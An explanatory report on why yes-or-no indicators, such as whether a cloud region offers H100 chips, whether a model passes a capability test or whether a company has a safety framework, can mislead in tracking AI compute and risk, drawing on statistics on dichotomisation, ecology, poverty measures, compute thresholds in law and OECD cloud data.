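# When presence-or-absence indicators mislead in tracking AI capabilities and risks

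## What presence indicators record and what they leave out

A presence indicator records only whether something exists, such as a type of chip in a country, a dangerous capability in an AI model, or a safety policy at a company. Governments, researchers and rating organisations use these indicators to track AI capabilities and risks. A "yes" or "no" is enough for some questions, but for others it stands in for a quantity whose size would change the conclusion.

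A simple example is a data set from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, that lists where seven cloud companies rent out computing power and which AI chip models are available in each place. A place with eight Nvidia H100 chips, the number in a standard server according to Amazon's product page *Amazon EC2 P5 instances*, would have the same H100 entry as a place with eighty thousand. The OECD warns users that the cloud companies do not disclose how many chips they have, and that an entry shows only that a chip is available.

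Gaps of that size exist. AWS links up to 20,000 H100s in a single cluster. To compare sites with different chips, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, uses H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s that would match a site's peak speed. It estimates that Google's Papillion data centre had about 80,000 H100e in August 2024 and Meta's Prometheus site about 760,000 by late May 2026.

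### The definition

Call the underlying quantity X and the cut-off c. The presence indicator I is then

I = 1 if X ≥ c
I = 0 if X < c

where 1 stands for "yes" and 0 for "no". Statisticians call this step, from a measured quantity to two classes, dichotomisation. For H100s at a cloud location, X is the number of H100s for rent there, and c is 1, since AWS also rents out a smaller server with a single H100.

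A "yes" establishes only that X is at least c. Nobody can work out a total, an average or a growth rate from n such entries, only that the total is at least n × c. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) reports an October 2023 census of six cloud companies, which found nine locations worldwide offering H100s. With a cut-off of one chip, those nine entries guarantee a total of at least nine chips, a minimum too low to be useful.

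### The things people measure this way

AI chips are processors that perform many simple calculations at once, which training and running an AI model requires. The world's stock passed the equivalent of 15 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). By then the H100 itself brought in less than a tenth of Nvidia's AI revenue, so a record that tracks only the H100 misses most of what the company now sells.

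A cloud region is a named location where a cloud provider rents out computing from one or more data centres. Customers choose which region their work runs in. The chips on offer vary by region, and some regions offer none suited to AI.

In a capability test, researchers give a model a series of tasks, such as finding software flaws or answering questions about laboratory biology, and score the results. The score depends partly on elicitation, the testers' effort to get the model's best performance.

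A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it tests for severe risks and responds to them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, lists twelve companies with such a policy. Nine of the twelve policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company promises stronger safeguards.

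Safeguards are measures meant to prevent harm from a model. They include filters that block certain requests or answers, rules about who may use the model, and protection against theft of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

### Every "yes" counts the same

Suppose country A has three cloud regions, with 8, 16 and 40 H100s, and country B has one region with 20,000. A leads three to one in number of regions, but B has 20,000 chips to A's 64.

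This does more harm the more the quantity varies above the cut-off. If every region held between 900 and 1,100 chips, counting regions would be a fair way to compare countries. Lehdonvirta and colleagues asked ten experts, three of them from large cloud companies, and heard that the number of chips of a given type probably varies a great deal between regions and providers. Some regions can have so few chips that only a few customers can use them at once, or that developers can train only models of limited size in a reasonable time. Recording such a region as a "yes" would mislead a government that wants to know whether anyone could train a large model on its territory.

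Presence indicators can also hide growth over time. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre in Denton, Texas, run by the cloud company CoreWeave, grew from about 7,800 H100e at the end of May 2025 to about 130,000 in late February 2026, an almost seventeenfold increase in nine months. A yes-or-no record of AI chips in Denton would have read "yes" on both dates.

Safeguards vary in strength, just as chips vary in number. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update*, a summary of international findings on AI safety, reports that safeguards against misuse have improved but remain fragile against sophisticated attacks. An indicator that records only whether a product has a filter gives the same result for a fragile filter and a robust one.

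### A small difference at the cut-off looks large

Suppose a model needs 50 correct answers out of 100 to get a "yes" for some dangerous capability. A model that scores 49 gets a "no", while models that score 51 and 98 both get a "yes".

Here the record shows a gap of two answers as the largest difference it can express, and doesn't show a gap of 47 at all. Medical statisticians have complained about this for decades, because doctors routinely split blood pressure, weight and cholesterol into normal and high. Altman and Royston (2006), in *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables*, point out that people just either side of a cut-off are treated as very different when they are very similar, and that considerable variation within each group can be lost.

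Chance makes this worse. If the 100 questions are a random sample of those the testers might have asked, the score of a model that gets half right on average will vary by about 5 points either side of 50 from one sample to the next. The difference between 49 and 51 is well within that range, so a second test with fresh questions could easily swap the two models' records.

Measurement error has a similar effect. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) covers sites with a planned capacity of roughly 100 megawatts (MW) or more, with a lower cut-off outside the United States. Epoch AI reports that its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. If that holds for planned capacity too, a US site estimated at 110 MW could plausibly have a true capacity anywhere from 79 to 154 MW, so it could easily fall below the cut-off.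 The largest planned site, Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, is clearly above it at about 2,263 MW.

A cut-off can also make steady progress look sudden. If successive versions of a model score 40, 45, 50 and 55, each improves on the last by five points, but the record is "no", "no", "yes", "yes". A reader who has only the record will conclude that the third version acquired an ability the second lacked.

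### "No" can mean "not found"

Suppose 40 of 100 data centres hold a restricted chip, and inspectors find it in 75% of the centres that have it. They record 30 "yes" and 70 "no", and 10 of the 70 are wrong.

Each of those ten is a false absence: a recorded "no" for something that is there but that nobody found. The 75% is the detection rate. Write s for the share of places that really have the thing and d for the detection rate. If inspectors never record a "yes" by mistake, the recorded share is s × d, here 0.40 × 0.75 = 0.30. Anyone who knows d can therefore recover the true share by division. The proportion of "no" entries that are false is

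s(1 − d) / (1 − sd)

which comes to 0.10 / 0.70, or about 14%. This proportion falls to zero only when d is 1 or when the thing is nowhere to begin with.

The theory comes mostly from ecology, where surveyors have long had to decide whether a species they didn't record was absent or merely missed. MacKenzie, Nichols and colleagues (2002), in *Estimating site occupancy rates when detection probabilities are less than one*, analysed a survey of frogs and toads at 32 wetlands in Maryland. They estimated that American toads lived at 49% of the sites, although observers had recorded them at only about 34%. For spring peepers, a small frog, the estimate was 85% and the observed figure was 83%. In the same survey, a missing record was therefore a more reliable sign of absence for spring peepers than for American toads.

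Ecologists estimate the detection rate by visiting each site more than once. *The Bees among Us*, a study of solitary bees, explains that finding a species at a site on some visits but not others shows how often a single visit misses it. Visiting each site only once can't provide this information, and neither can running a capability test only once.

False absences do not fall evenly. Royle and Nichols (2003), in *Estimating Abundance from Repeated Presence–Absence Data or Point Counts*, give the formula for a site with N animals, each of which an observer has a chance r of noticing:

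p = 1 − (1 − r)^N

where p is the chance of noticing at least one. With r at 0.1, an observer detects a lone animal 10% of the time, a group of five 41% of the time and a group of twenty 88% of the time. So the cases a survey misses are mostly the small ones. The formula assumes that observers notice each animal independently of the others, and this limits how far it carries over to AI. Chips in one building are not independent, since an inspector who gets through the door will probably find all of them. It suits separate smuggled shipments better, or separate small data centres. Epoch AI does find sites below 100 MW harder to locate, and notes that together they can add up to a significant amount of power.

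Concealment also makes large quantities less likely to be detected. One expert who spoke to Lehdonvirta and colleagues argued that if advanced chips were reaching China despite American export controls, they were probably going into private clusters, which a census of public cloud services would not cover. Similarly, capability testers who use weak elicitation may record "no" for an ability that a more determined user would bring out.

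Recording X instead of I would fix the two problems that come from the cut-off, because it would show that one region has 8 chips and another 20,000, or that two models are two answers apart. False absence would remain, because the recorded X would still be zero for a chip that nobody found. Correcting that requires a better search or an estimate of how much the search misses.

### Facts that are yes-or-no by nature

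Some presence indicators have no underlying quantity. For example, California's Senate Bill 53, which requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework, is either in force or not, and a company either has published a framework or has not. A simple check is whether it makes sense to ask "how much?" The question makes sense for H100s in a region, a model's skill at finding software flaws and the strength of a filter, but not for whether a law is in force, so a "yes" to that leaves nothing out.

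Quantities seem to be more common than yes-or-no properties, at least in medicine. *Prognostic study of continuous variables*, a paper on childhood leukaemia, reports that a factor that helps predict the course of a disease can be yes-or-no by nature but more often has several levels or a continuous range.

A natural yes-or-no fact can mislead when someone uses it as evidence about a quantity. Whether a company has a safety framework is a yes-or-no fact, but how far it has committed itself to managing its risks well is a matter of degree. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. All twelve companies had a framework, but their scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. A framework's content can also change while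 the answer remains "yes". Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has had nine versions of its policy since September 2023, according to METR's *Published company policies*.

False absences can occur even when the underlying fact is naturally yes-or-no. For example, an outsider can easily record that a company has no contract with an army when it has signed one in secret.

### Why people use presence indicators

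Presence indicators appeal partly because decisions are often yes-or-no. *Choosing the most appropriate cut-point for continuous variables* (Tustumi, 2022) argues that a doctor has to decide whether to operate, and a cut-off turns a laboratory value into something to act on. A regulator who must approve or block a model is in a similar position. This is a good reason to apply a cut-off when making the decision, but a weaker reason to discard the measurement beforehand. *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)*, a guide for cancer researchers, makes the same distinction, noting that decisions require categories even though statistical analysis does not.

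Recording presence also takes less work than counting. Royle and Nichols note that surveys of presence are relatively easy and efficient because nobody has to count the animals. The OECD can likewise list chip models by running automated queries on cloud companies' public systems, without privileged access, whereas counting the chips would mean getting inside data centres.

Outsiders can also check the result. Google Cloud publishes the chip models available in each of its zones, the subdivisions of a cloud region, so anyone can verify an entry for Google. An estimate of the number of chips in the same zone would depend on assumptions about power, cooling and floor space, and two competent analysts could disagree widely.

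Often, though, owners disclose only presence. None of the ten experts whom Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed would or could say how many chips any region has, or where the public might find a figure. Large customers learn little more. The *US ATLAS and US CMS HPC and Cloud Blueprint* (2023), a computing plan for the American groups in two experiments at the CERN physics laboratory, describes the capacity of cloud regions as confidential. The cloud companies' staff advise such customers on which regions are big enough for their work, but disclose few details. The OECD calls its reliance on public information pragmatic and hopes to add energy use and estimates of data-centre capacity later.

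## Deciding whether a yes-or-no measure is enough

Reducing a quantity to a yes-or-no measure, called dichotomisation, loses information, and the loss can be measured. Statisticians have worked it out most fully for the common task of checking whether two quantities are correlated, such as a country's computing power and the number of large AI models its companies train.

The usual measure of such a relationship is the correlation, which ranges from −1 to 1. It is 0 when two quantities have no straight-line relationship and 1 when they rise together exactly along a straight line. If both quantities follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) and a researcher records one of them only as above or below its median, the correlation shrinks to about 0.80 of its true value, so 0.50 becomes 0.40. *The Cost of Dichotomization* (Cohen, 1983) explains this result and calculates the equivalent loss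 in sample size.

### Where the 0.80 comes from

If a normally distributed quantity X is split at its median, the cases in the upper half lie on average 0.798 standard deviations above the mean, and the cases in the lower half lie on average the same distance below it. Someone who has only the yes-or-no record knows only which half a case belongs to, so their best guess for X, in standard deviations from the mean, is either +0.798 or −0.798.

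Those two values have a variance of 0.798², or 0.637, while X itself has a variance of 1. The record therefore keeps about 64% of the variation in X and loses the 36% that lay inside the two halves. The correlation shrinks by the square root of 0.637, which is 0.798 again. For a cut-off at any point, the formula is

r′ = r × h / √(p(1 − p))

where r is the correlation before the split, r′ the correlation after it, p the share of cases recorded as "yes", and h the height of the normal curve at the cut-off. At the median, p is 0.5 and h is 0.399, so the multiplier is 0.399 / 0.5 = 0.798.

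The chance of detecting a real correlation depends roughly on the number of cases multiplied by r². A median split multiplies r² by 0.637, so 100 split cases give about the same chance of detection as 64 cases with their original measurements. *On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables* (MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues, 2002) works through a study of 50 people with a true correlation of 0.40. The study has an 84% chance of detecting the relationship with the original measurements and a 63% chance after a median split. A study of 32 people using the original measurements would also have a 63% chance, so the split is equivalent to discarding 36% of the sample. Cohen, using slightly different examples, puts the loss at about 38% and calculates that a study needing 84 cases with the original measurements would need 133 after a split.

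Most presence indicators don't divide cases in half, and the loss grows as the cut-off moves away from the middle. The table uses Cohen's multipliers. Its last column is 1 divided by the share of variation kept.

| Cut-off | Share recorded "yes" | Correlation multiplied by | Variation kept | Sample needed, compared with measuring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the median | 50% | 0.80 | 64% | 1.6 times |
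| 0.5 standard deviations above | 31% | 0.76 | 58% | 1.7 times |
| 1 standard deviation above | 16% | 0.66 | 44% | 2.3 times |
| 1.5 standard deviations above | 7% | 0.52 | 27% | 3.7 times |

The losses are the same for a cut-off equally far below the median, which nearly everything passes.

Splitting both quantities weakens the correlation more than splitting one. If two quantities correlate at 0.50 and a researcher splits each at its median, the two yes-or-no records correlate at only 0.33. Cohen assumed that the correlation should be multiplied by 0.798 twice, but MacCallum and colleagues correct this to 2 × arcsin(r) / π, where r is the original correlation and the angle is in radians. The two methods nearly agree for weak correlations, but for a correlation of 0.90, Cohen's gives 0.57 and the correct formula gives 0.71.

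Using a few more groups recovers most of the variation lost by splitting a measure in two. By the same calculation, three equal groups keep 79% of the variation and four keep 86%. Altman and Royston likewise say that the loss can be quite small with four or five groups. This is a good reason to prefer a graded scale to a yes-or-no measure when full measurement is impossible.

All these figures assume normal distributions. Cohen thought the multipliers might be 1% to 15% higher in real data, which would make the loss a little smaller. Quantities with a long upper tail lose more information. Royston, Altman and Sauerbrei (2006), in *Dichotomizing continuous predictors in multiple regression*, report that a median split keeps only 48% of the information when the quantity follows an exponential distribution, in which small values are common and large ones rare.

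AI chip counts have an even longer tail. The four cloud regions in the earlier example have 8, 16, 40 and 20,000 H100s. A median split groups 8 with 16 and 40 with 20,000, which keeps a third of the variation. A cut-off of one chip gives "yes" for all four regions and keeps none of the variation.

### Splits can also produce wrong answers

Splitting a measure into yes or no can make a correlation stronger by chance, although researchers sometimes defend the split as cautious because they assume only a strong relationship would survive it. MacCallum and colleagues drew 10,000 random samples of 50 cases from a population with a true correlation of 0.30. In 24% of the samples, the correlation was higher after the split than before. Someone who tries both versions and reports the stronger one will therefore sometimes exaggerate the relationship.

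Choosing the cut-off after looking at the data is worse. Royston and colleagues describe how some medical researchers try every possible cut-off and keep the one that gives the clearest result. When no relationship exists, this method finds one 25% to 50% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. Cut-offs can also differ between studies. Researchers studying one tumour measurement in breast cancer had used 19 different cut-offs, which made their results hard to compare. Anyone building an AI index should fix the cut-off before collecting the data and publish it.

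Splitting a measurement into yes or no can also distort a comparison between two groups, and in one trial it would have hidden a drug's benefit. Royston and colleagues reanalysed a trial of azathioprine in 207 patients with a liver disease. By chance, the treated and untreated groups differed in bilirubin, a substance in the blood that strongly predicts survival in this disease. With no correction, the death rate among treated patients looked 17% lower. When the researchers corrected for three other factors and for bilirubin split at its median, it looked 24% lower, and chance could still easily explain the result. When they used the actual bilirubin measurements instead, it looked 39% lower, and chance was an unlikely explanation.

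The same could happen in a comparison of AI products with and without a misuse filter. Products with more users will have more incidents, so the analyst has to correct for the number of users. If the analyst knows only whether each product has many or few users, the correction will miss part of the difference in users, and that part will look like an effect of the filter.

### Headcounts and gaps in measuring poverty

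Economists met this problem when they tried to measure poverty. The simplest approach sets a poverty line and counts the people below it. The share of the population below the line is the headcount ratio:

H = q / n

where q is the number of poor people and n the whole population. Sen (1976), in *Poverty: An Ordinal Approach to Measurement*, called this a very crude index, because it can stay constant while the poor fall much further below the line. Economists were relying on it heavily all the same. A lively debate over whether rural poverty in India had risen rested almost entirely on headcounts.

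Sen proposed that a poverty measure should rise when a poor person loses income and when a poor person's money passes to someone richer. The headcount meets neither condition. Sen's index combined the headcount with the average income shortfall of the poor and the inequality among them.

Foster, Greer and Thorbecke (2010), in *The Foster-Greer-Thorbecke Poverty Measures*, look back on a simpler family of measures that they published in 1984, after work on food poverty in Kenya. The World Bank and many United Nations agencies now report these measures regularly. The formula is

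P(α) = (1/n) × Σ ((z − y) / z)^α

where z is the poverty line, y is a poor person's income, and the sum runs over poor people only. The fraction (z − y) / z is that person's shortfall as a share of the line. The number α sets how much weight large shortfalls get. With α = 0, every poor person counts as 1 and the formula gives the headcount. With α = 1 it gives the gap index, which is the headcount multiplied by the average shortfall of the poor. With α = 2 it squares each shortfall, so the poorest people count for much more.

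In a group of ten people with a poverty line of 10, three are poor. If each of the three has an income of 9, each falls short by 0.1 of the line, and the gap index is 3 × 0.1 / 10 = 0.03. If each has an income of 1, each falls short by 0.9 of the line, and the gap index is 0.27. Poverty by this measure is nine times as deep in the second case, but the headcount is 30% in both.

| Incomes of the three poor people | Headcount | Gap index (α = 1) | Squared gap (α = 2) |
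|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 9, 9 | 30% | 0.03 | 0.003 |
| 5, 5, 5 | 30% | 0.15 | 0.075 |
| 1, 5, 9 | 30% | 0.15 | 0.107 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 30% | 0.27 | 0.243 |

The headcount can fall even when the poorest person becomes poorer. If three poor people have incomes of 1, 5 and 9, transferring 1 from the poorest to the richest of them changes the incomes to 0, 5 and 10, which brings the third person up to the poverty line. The headcount falls from 30% to 20%, the gap index stays at 0.15, and the squared gap rises from 0.107 to 0.125. A government could report progress, no change or decline from the same transfer, depending on which measure it chose.

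The choice of measure affects how governments spend money. *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality*, a World Bank handbook, describes an official with a fixed budget who wants to reduce the number of people below the poverty line as much as possible. The official first helps the two people closest to the line, who have incomes of $1,000 and $800. The remaining $600 is too little to lift either of the two poorest people over the line. Giving it to them would not change the count, so the official has no reason to spend it. A company that wants to pass as many items as possible on a safety checklist has a similar incentive to fix its near misses and neglect its worst failings.

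Sen wanted to keep the headcount because the average shortfall ignores how many people are poor. One person with no income produces a larger average shortfall than a million people with incomes at half the poverty line. A good measure needs both the number of cases and their size. For computing power, multiplying the number of regions by the average number of chips in each gives the total. Neither the gap index, which measures distance below a line, nor the chip total, which measures an amount above one, can be calculated from a count alone.

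### When a yes-or-no record is enough

The statistical case against reducing a quantity to yes or no depends on its effect growing fairly steadily with its size, but sometimes the first unit has almost all the effect. If a thief copies the weights of an AI model, the first copy does almost all the damage, because the thief can then make as many more as storage allows. The developer needs to know whether the weights have been copied, and knowing how many copies exist adds little.

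Statisticians accept this exception but disagree about how broad it should be. *Breaking up is Hard to Do* (2002), a critique of the practice, allows a split when the quantity is highly skewed or has a nonlinear relation to the outcome. Cohen agrees that a split can strengthen a correlation when the effect jumps at some point, but he would still keep the measurements and fit a curve to them. His advice seems safer when nobody knows the shape of the relation, because a yes-or-no record lacks the detail needed to tell a jump from a curve.

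MacCallum and colleagues give the example of asking people how many cigarettes they smoke a day. Many answer zero, and the rest give a wide range of numbers. Smokers and non-smokers are two real groups, so recording "smoker" or "non-smoker" makes sense, but it loses the difference between one cigarette and forty. AI chips have the same pattern, since many places have none and the others have anything from a few to tens of thousands. The natural solution is to record whether a place has any chips and, if it does, how many.

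Yes-or-no decisions need a cut-off, but Royston and colleagues recommend first combining the full measurements into one risk score and dividing only that score into classes. They did this for the liver patients and got four groups whose chance of surviving three years ranged from about 25% to 90%.

Converting test scores to yes-or-no results before combining them, rather than after, can change which model looks more dangerous. Suppose a regulator gives models two tests of the same dangerous skill and restricts any model that averages 60 or more. Model A scores 51 and 51, and model B scores 49 and 95. Their averages are 51 and 72, so the regulator restricts only B. If the regulator had first converted each score to yes or no at a cutoff of 50, A would have two "yes" results and B one, so A would look more dangerous.

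Higher agreement between raters is a weaker argument for yes-or-no measures than it seems, because yes-or-no answers often match by chance. Two people scoring company policies will match far more often if they answer "yes" or "no" than if they choose a number from 0 to 100. Suppose two raters' scores correlate at 0.80, and each rater's scores are then split at the median. The raters will give the same answer for about 80% of the policies, but coin tosses would match for 50%, and the correlation between the raters' answers is only 0.59. In a simulation by MacCallum and colleagues, a split had almost the same effect, reducing a measure's reliability from 0.80 to about 0.60.

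Agreement is even weaker evidence of reliability when one answer is rare. If two raters each say "yes" at random to 10% of the policies, they will agree on about 82% of them. The argument does hold for facts that need little judgement. Two people who check whether a company has published a safety framework will nearly always agree, because the answer is easy to verify.

### Training-compute thresholds in law

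A law needs a trigger that companies can check in advance and a court can verify. Most recent laws on advanced AI use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a legal study, the first compute threshold to take effect was in President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked.

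The current thresholds differ by a factor of ten:

- In the European Union, the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A guide by Tech Jack Solutions explains that a developer can rebut the presumption but carries the burden of doing so.
- In California, Senate Bill 53 applies to general-purpose models above 10^26 operations. FPF's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that the total includes later modifications as well as the original training run.
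- In New York, the RAISE Act also uses 10^26. IAPP's *The new frontier* reports that an amendment signed in March 2026 brought the state's law into line with California's.

Both state laws use a second cut-off, $500 million in annual revenue, to identify large developers. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

A developer can estimate its position before training begins. A common rule of thumb is six operations for each parameter (each number in the model) and each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. A model with 500 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need

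6 × (5 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 4.5 × 10^25 operations.

A model that took 9.5 × 10^25 operations to train is above the European threshold and below the American ones. California also counts later modifications, so if the developer uses another 1 × 10^25 operations to refine the model, the total reaches 1.05 × 10^26 and California's law covers it.

These records matter because the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Its powers include evaluating models, restricting their access to the market and fining developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

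The main criticism is that compute is a poor guide to danger. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an earlier, broader AI bill in 2024, objecting that it set strict standards by model size without properly considering whether the model was used in high-risk settings, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Better training methods add to the problem. If they cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 3.3 × 10^25 next year and 1.1 × 10^25 the year after. A fixed threshold of 10^26 would then miss models as capable as those it was meant to catch.

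OpenAI has called for national safety requirements based on capability rather than compute, Xinhua reports. OpenAI's own documents use both approaches. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with the law, depends on the legal compute thresholds, while its separate *Preparedness Framework*, which sets out the company's own approach to severe risks, doesn't use them.

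The case for a compute threshold is practical. A developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will use before it starts, and can calculate the total from its own records. A capability test needs a finished model, and its result depends on how hard the testers try. If a legal duty depended on the test, a developer might not know whether the law applied until after training, and would have a reason to test less thoroughly. A compute threshold also spares small developers from having to prove that their models are harmless.

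This defence is convincing if the threshold only selects models for closer attention. The European presumption works that way, because a developer can present evidence about the model itself. The state laws mostly require developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, so the developer of a harmless model above the threshold has to do some paperwork. A ban on every model above 10^26 operations, or a promise that every model below that number is safe, would be much harder to defend. If training methods keep improving, even a threshold that only selects models will need regular revision.

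### Four questions to ask

Anyone who has to build or judge a yes-or-no measure can test it with four questions:

1. Does the effect grow with size?
2. How widely do the "yes" cases vary?
3. How surely would presence be found?
4. Would size change the decision?

More computing power clearly has a greater effect on AI development, while the theft of a model's weights has almost its full effect once one copy is taken. If nobody knows whether the amount matters, it is safer to assume that it does and to measure it in at least a sample of cases.

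Variation decides whether a count can stand in for a total. Let v be the standard deviation of the "yes" cases divided by their mean. If n cases vary independently, their total will typically differ from n times the mean by a fraction of about

v / √n

If three regions have between 900 and 1,100 chips each, evenly spread over that range, v is about 0.06 and the typical error is 3%. If v is 2, which is plausible for a quantity with a few huge cases, the typical error is 115% for three regions and 20% for a hundred. Counts therefore work better for comparing large groups than small ones, and most countries have few cloud regions.

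The lower the detection rate, the less reliable a "no" is. In the earlier example of 100 data centres, the detection rate was 75% and 14% of the "no" entries were wrong. If the detection rate had been 25%, a third of them would have been wrong.

Users can find out whether size would change their decision by considering what they would do at the smallest and largest plausible values. For example, a government might want to know whether anyone could train a large model on its territory, where "large" means above California's threshold of 10^26 operations. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second at its peak, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. A region with 20,000 H100s would reach the threshold in about 145 days. A region with eight would take about 990 years, so the government would act only on the first.

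A yes-or-no record is enough if the effect does not grow with size or if no plausible size would change the decision, provided the search is good. If the effect does grow with size and a plausible size could change the decision, a count of "yes" cases is enough only if the cases are similar in size or very numerous. Otherwise, someone has to measure or estimate the size.

| What the user wants to know | Does the effect grow with size? | How widely do "yes" cases vary? | How surely would presence be found? | Would size change the decision? | What to record |
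|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could a cloud region train a very large model? | Yes | From a few chips to tens of thousands | Very surely, if providers publish their chip types | Yes | Number of chips |
| Has a thief copied a model's weights? | Hardly | Little that matters | Poorly, because thieves hide | No | Presence, and how thorough the search was |
| Has a company met a legal duty to publish a safety framework? | No | Not relevant to the duty | Very surely | No | Presence |

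## Measuring a country's AI computing power

Governments compare countries' AI computing power when they plan subsidies for data centres, design export controls or work out which AI developers fall under their laws. Cloud companies keep the number of chips at each site secret, so the first attempt at a world map recorded only where AI chips were available. Researchers have since begun to estimate amounts from outside the companies, and their estimates rank the leading countries differently.

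### The Oxford census

In October 2023, Lehdonvirta and colleagues took a census of the cloud regions offered by six large providers: AWS, Microsoft and Google from the United States, and Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent from China. They identified 187 regions from the providers' websites and customer interfaces, and assigned each one to a country. The regions were in 39 countries.

For each region, they then recorded "yes" or "no" for whether it offered each of five Nvidia chips. The H100, new in 2023, was the most powerful chip for training common AI models. The A100 dated from 2020 and the V100 from 2017. No region offered the H800 or A800, which Nvidia had designed to stay within American limits on exports to China. The US government soon extended the limits to cover both chips.

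The researchers added up the entries by country. These are some of the results:

| | Cloud regions | With any of the five chips | With H100 | With A100 | With V100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 36 | 27 | 0 | 9 | 19 |
| United States | 27 | 22 | 8 | 18 | 17 |
| Netherlands | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Sweden | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Finland | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| World | 187 | 101 | 9 | 48 | 81 |

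They also grouped countries by the best chip available. Seventeen had A100s or H100s, which suit training new models, and the researchers called these the "Compute North". Thirteen had only V100s, which are better suited to running finished models, and formed the "Compute South". Every other country was in the "Compute Desert". A government can learn more from this graded scale than from a plain "yes", but the scale puts the United States in the same group as Sweden, which had a single region with A100s.

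The census left out Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, for logistical reasons. It also left out government supercomputers and the private clusters of linked chips that companies such as Meta build for themselves.

### The OECD's tiers

The OECD worked with Oxford researchers to turn the census into a regular indicator. Their working paper, *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence*, describes the method. According to the OECD's *The geography of AI compute*, the indicator counts the regions of nine providers, which together receive over 70% of the world's spending on public cloud services.

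The data now online are more detailed. The OECD records chips by zone instead of by region and sorts every chip model into one of four tiers.

| Tier | Work the chips can do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Training, fine-tuning and inference | A40, A100, H100, B300 |
| 2 | Fine-tuning and inference | A10, V100 |
| 3 | Inference only | T4 |
| 4 | No AI work | P100 |

Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further for a particular purpose, and inference means running it. Each zone takes the tier of the best chip it offers. This is a good way to find places with no chip suitable for training, since a zone in tier 2 or below has none, but a poor way to compare the places that have them. A zone with one server of A100s and a thousand T4s is in tier 1, and so is a zone with only B300s, a far newer Nvidia chip. If a provider replaces every A100 in a zone with a B300, the zone stays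 in tier 1.

The OECD also publishes the share of each country's zones that fall in each tier, but a small country can score very well on this measure. A country with two zones, both in tier 1, scores 100%, while a country with 60 zones, 30 of them in tier 1, scores 50% despite having fifteen times as many places to train a model. The OECD publishes the number of zones offering each chip model too, which is a better starting point for judging how modern a country's chips are.

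Coverage has also changed. The 2023 census included Huawei, but the automated data does not yet include it, and the OECD's list of classified chips contains none of Huawei's. A fall in China's count between the two versions could therefore result from Huawei's absence. The OECD advises caution when comparing versions.

### The H100-equivalent

Converting chips to H100-equivalents shows how much a tier can hide. The formula is

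H100e = Σ (nᵢ × sᵢ) / s(H100)

where nᵢ is the number of chips of model i, sᵢ is that model's peak speed and s(H100) is the H100's. You, Somala and Edelman (2025), in *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, explain that Epoch AI uses the chip's highest rating for numbers of 8 bits or more. For the H100 this is about 1,979 trillion operations per second, roughly twice its speed with the 16-bit numbers common in training.

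Take Huawei's Ascend 910C, the company's main AI chip in 2025. Huawei has published no 8-bit rating for it, so You and colleagues assume twice the 16-bit speed, or 1,500 to 1,600 trillion operations per second. The lower figure gives

1,500 / 1,979 = 0.76

so 100,000 of these chips would make 76,000 H100e.

The same calculation with Nvidia's specifications gives about 0.15 H100e for an A40 and 0.32 for an A100. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) gives about 2.5 for a B300. The OECD places all three chips in tier 1, but a thousand A40s would come to 150 H100e and a thousand B300s to 2,500, about 17 times as much.

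ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which uses the same unit, cautions against relying on peak operations alone, partly because memory speed also matters. When a language model writes text, the chip has to read the model's weights from memory for each new token, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. Nvidia's H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, has a peak speed of 296 trillion operations per second, or 0.15 H100e. But it reads memory at about 4.0 terabytes per second, compared with 3.35 for the H100. The formula therefore greatly understates the H20's usefulness for some inference work, where it performs close to an H100 or better.

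Networking matters more for training. Twenty thousand H100s in one well-connected cluster can train a large model together. Doing so would be difficult with the same number spread over two hundred sites, even though the total is 20,000 H100e in both cases. Software matters too. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable, and expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them. A Chinese chip and an American chip with the same H100e may therefore deliver quite different amounts of training.

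These flaws are tolerable when comparing countries whose totals differ by a factor of five or ten. They matter more when two countries have similar totals, or when one relies mainly on chips built for inference.

### China's 27 regions and America's 22

Of the 101 regions with AI chips in October 2023, China had 27 and the United States had 22, which puts China ahead by about a fifth. But in May 2025, Epoch AI found that the United States had about three-quarters of the world's computing performance in clusters of GPUs (the kind of chip that Nvidia sells for AI), five times China's 15%.

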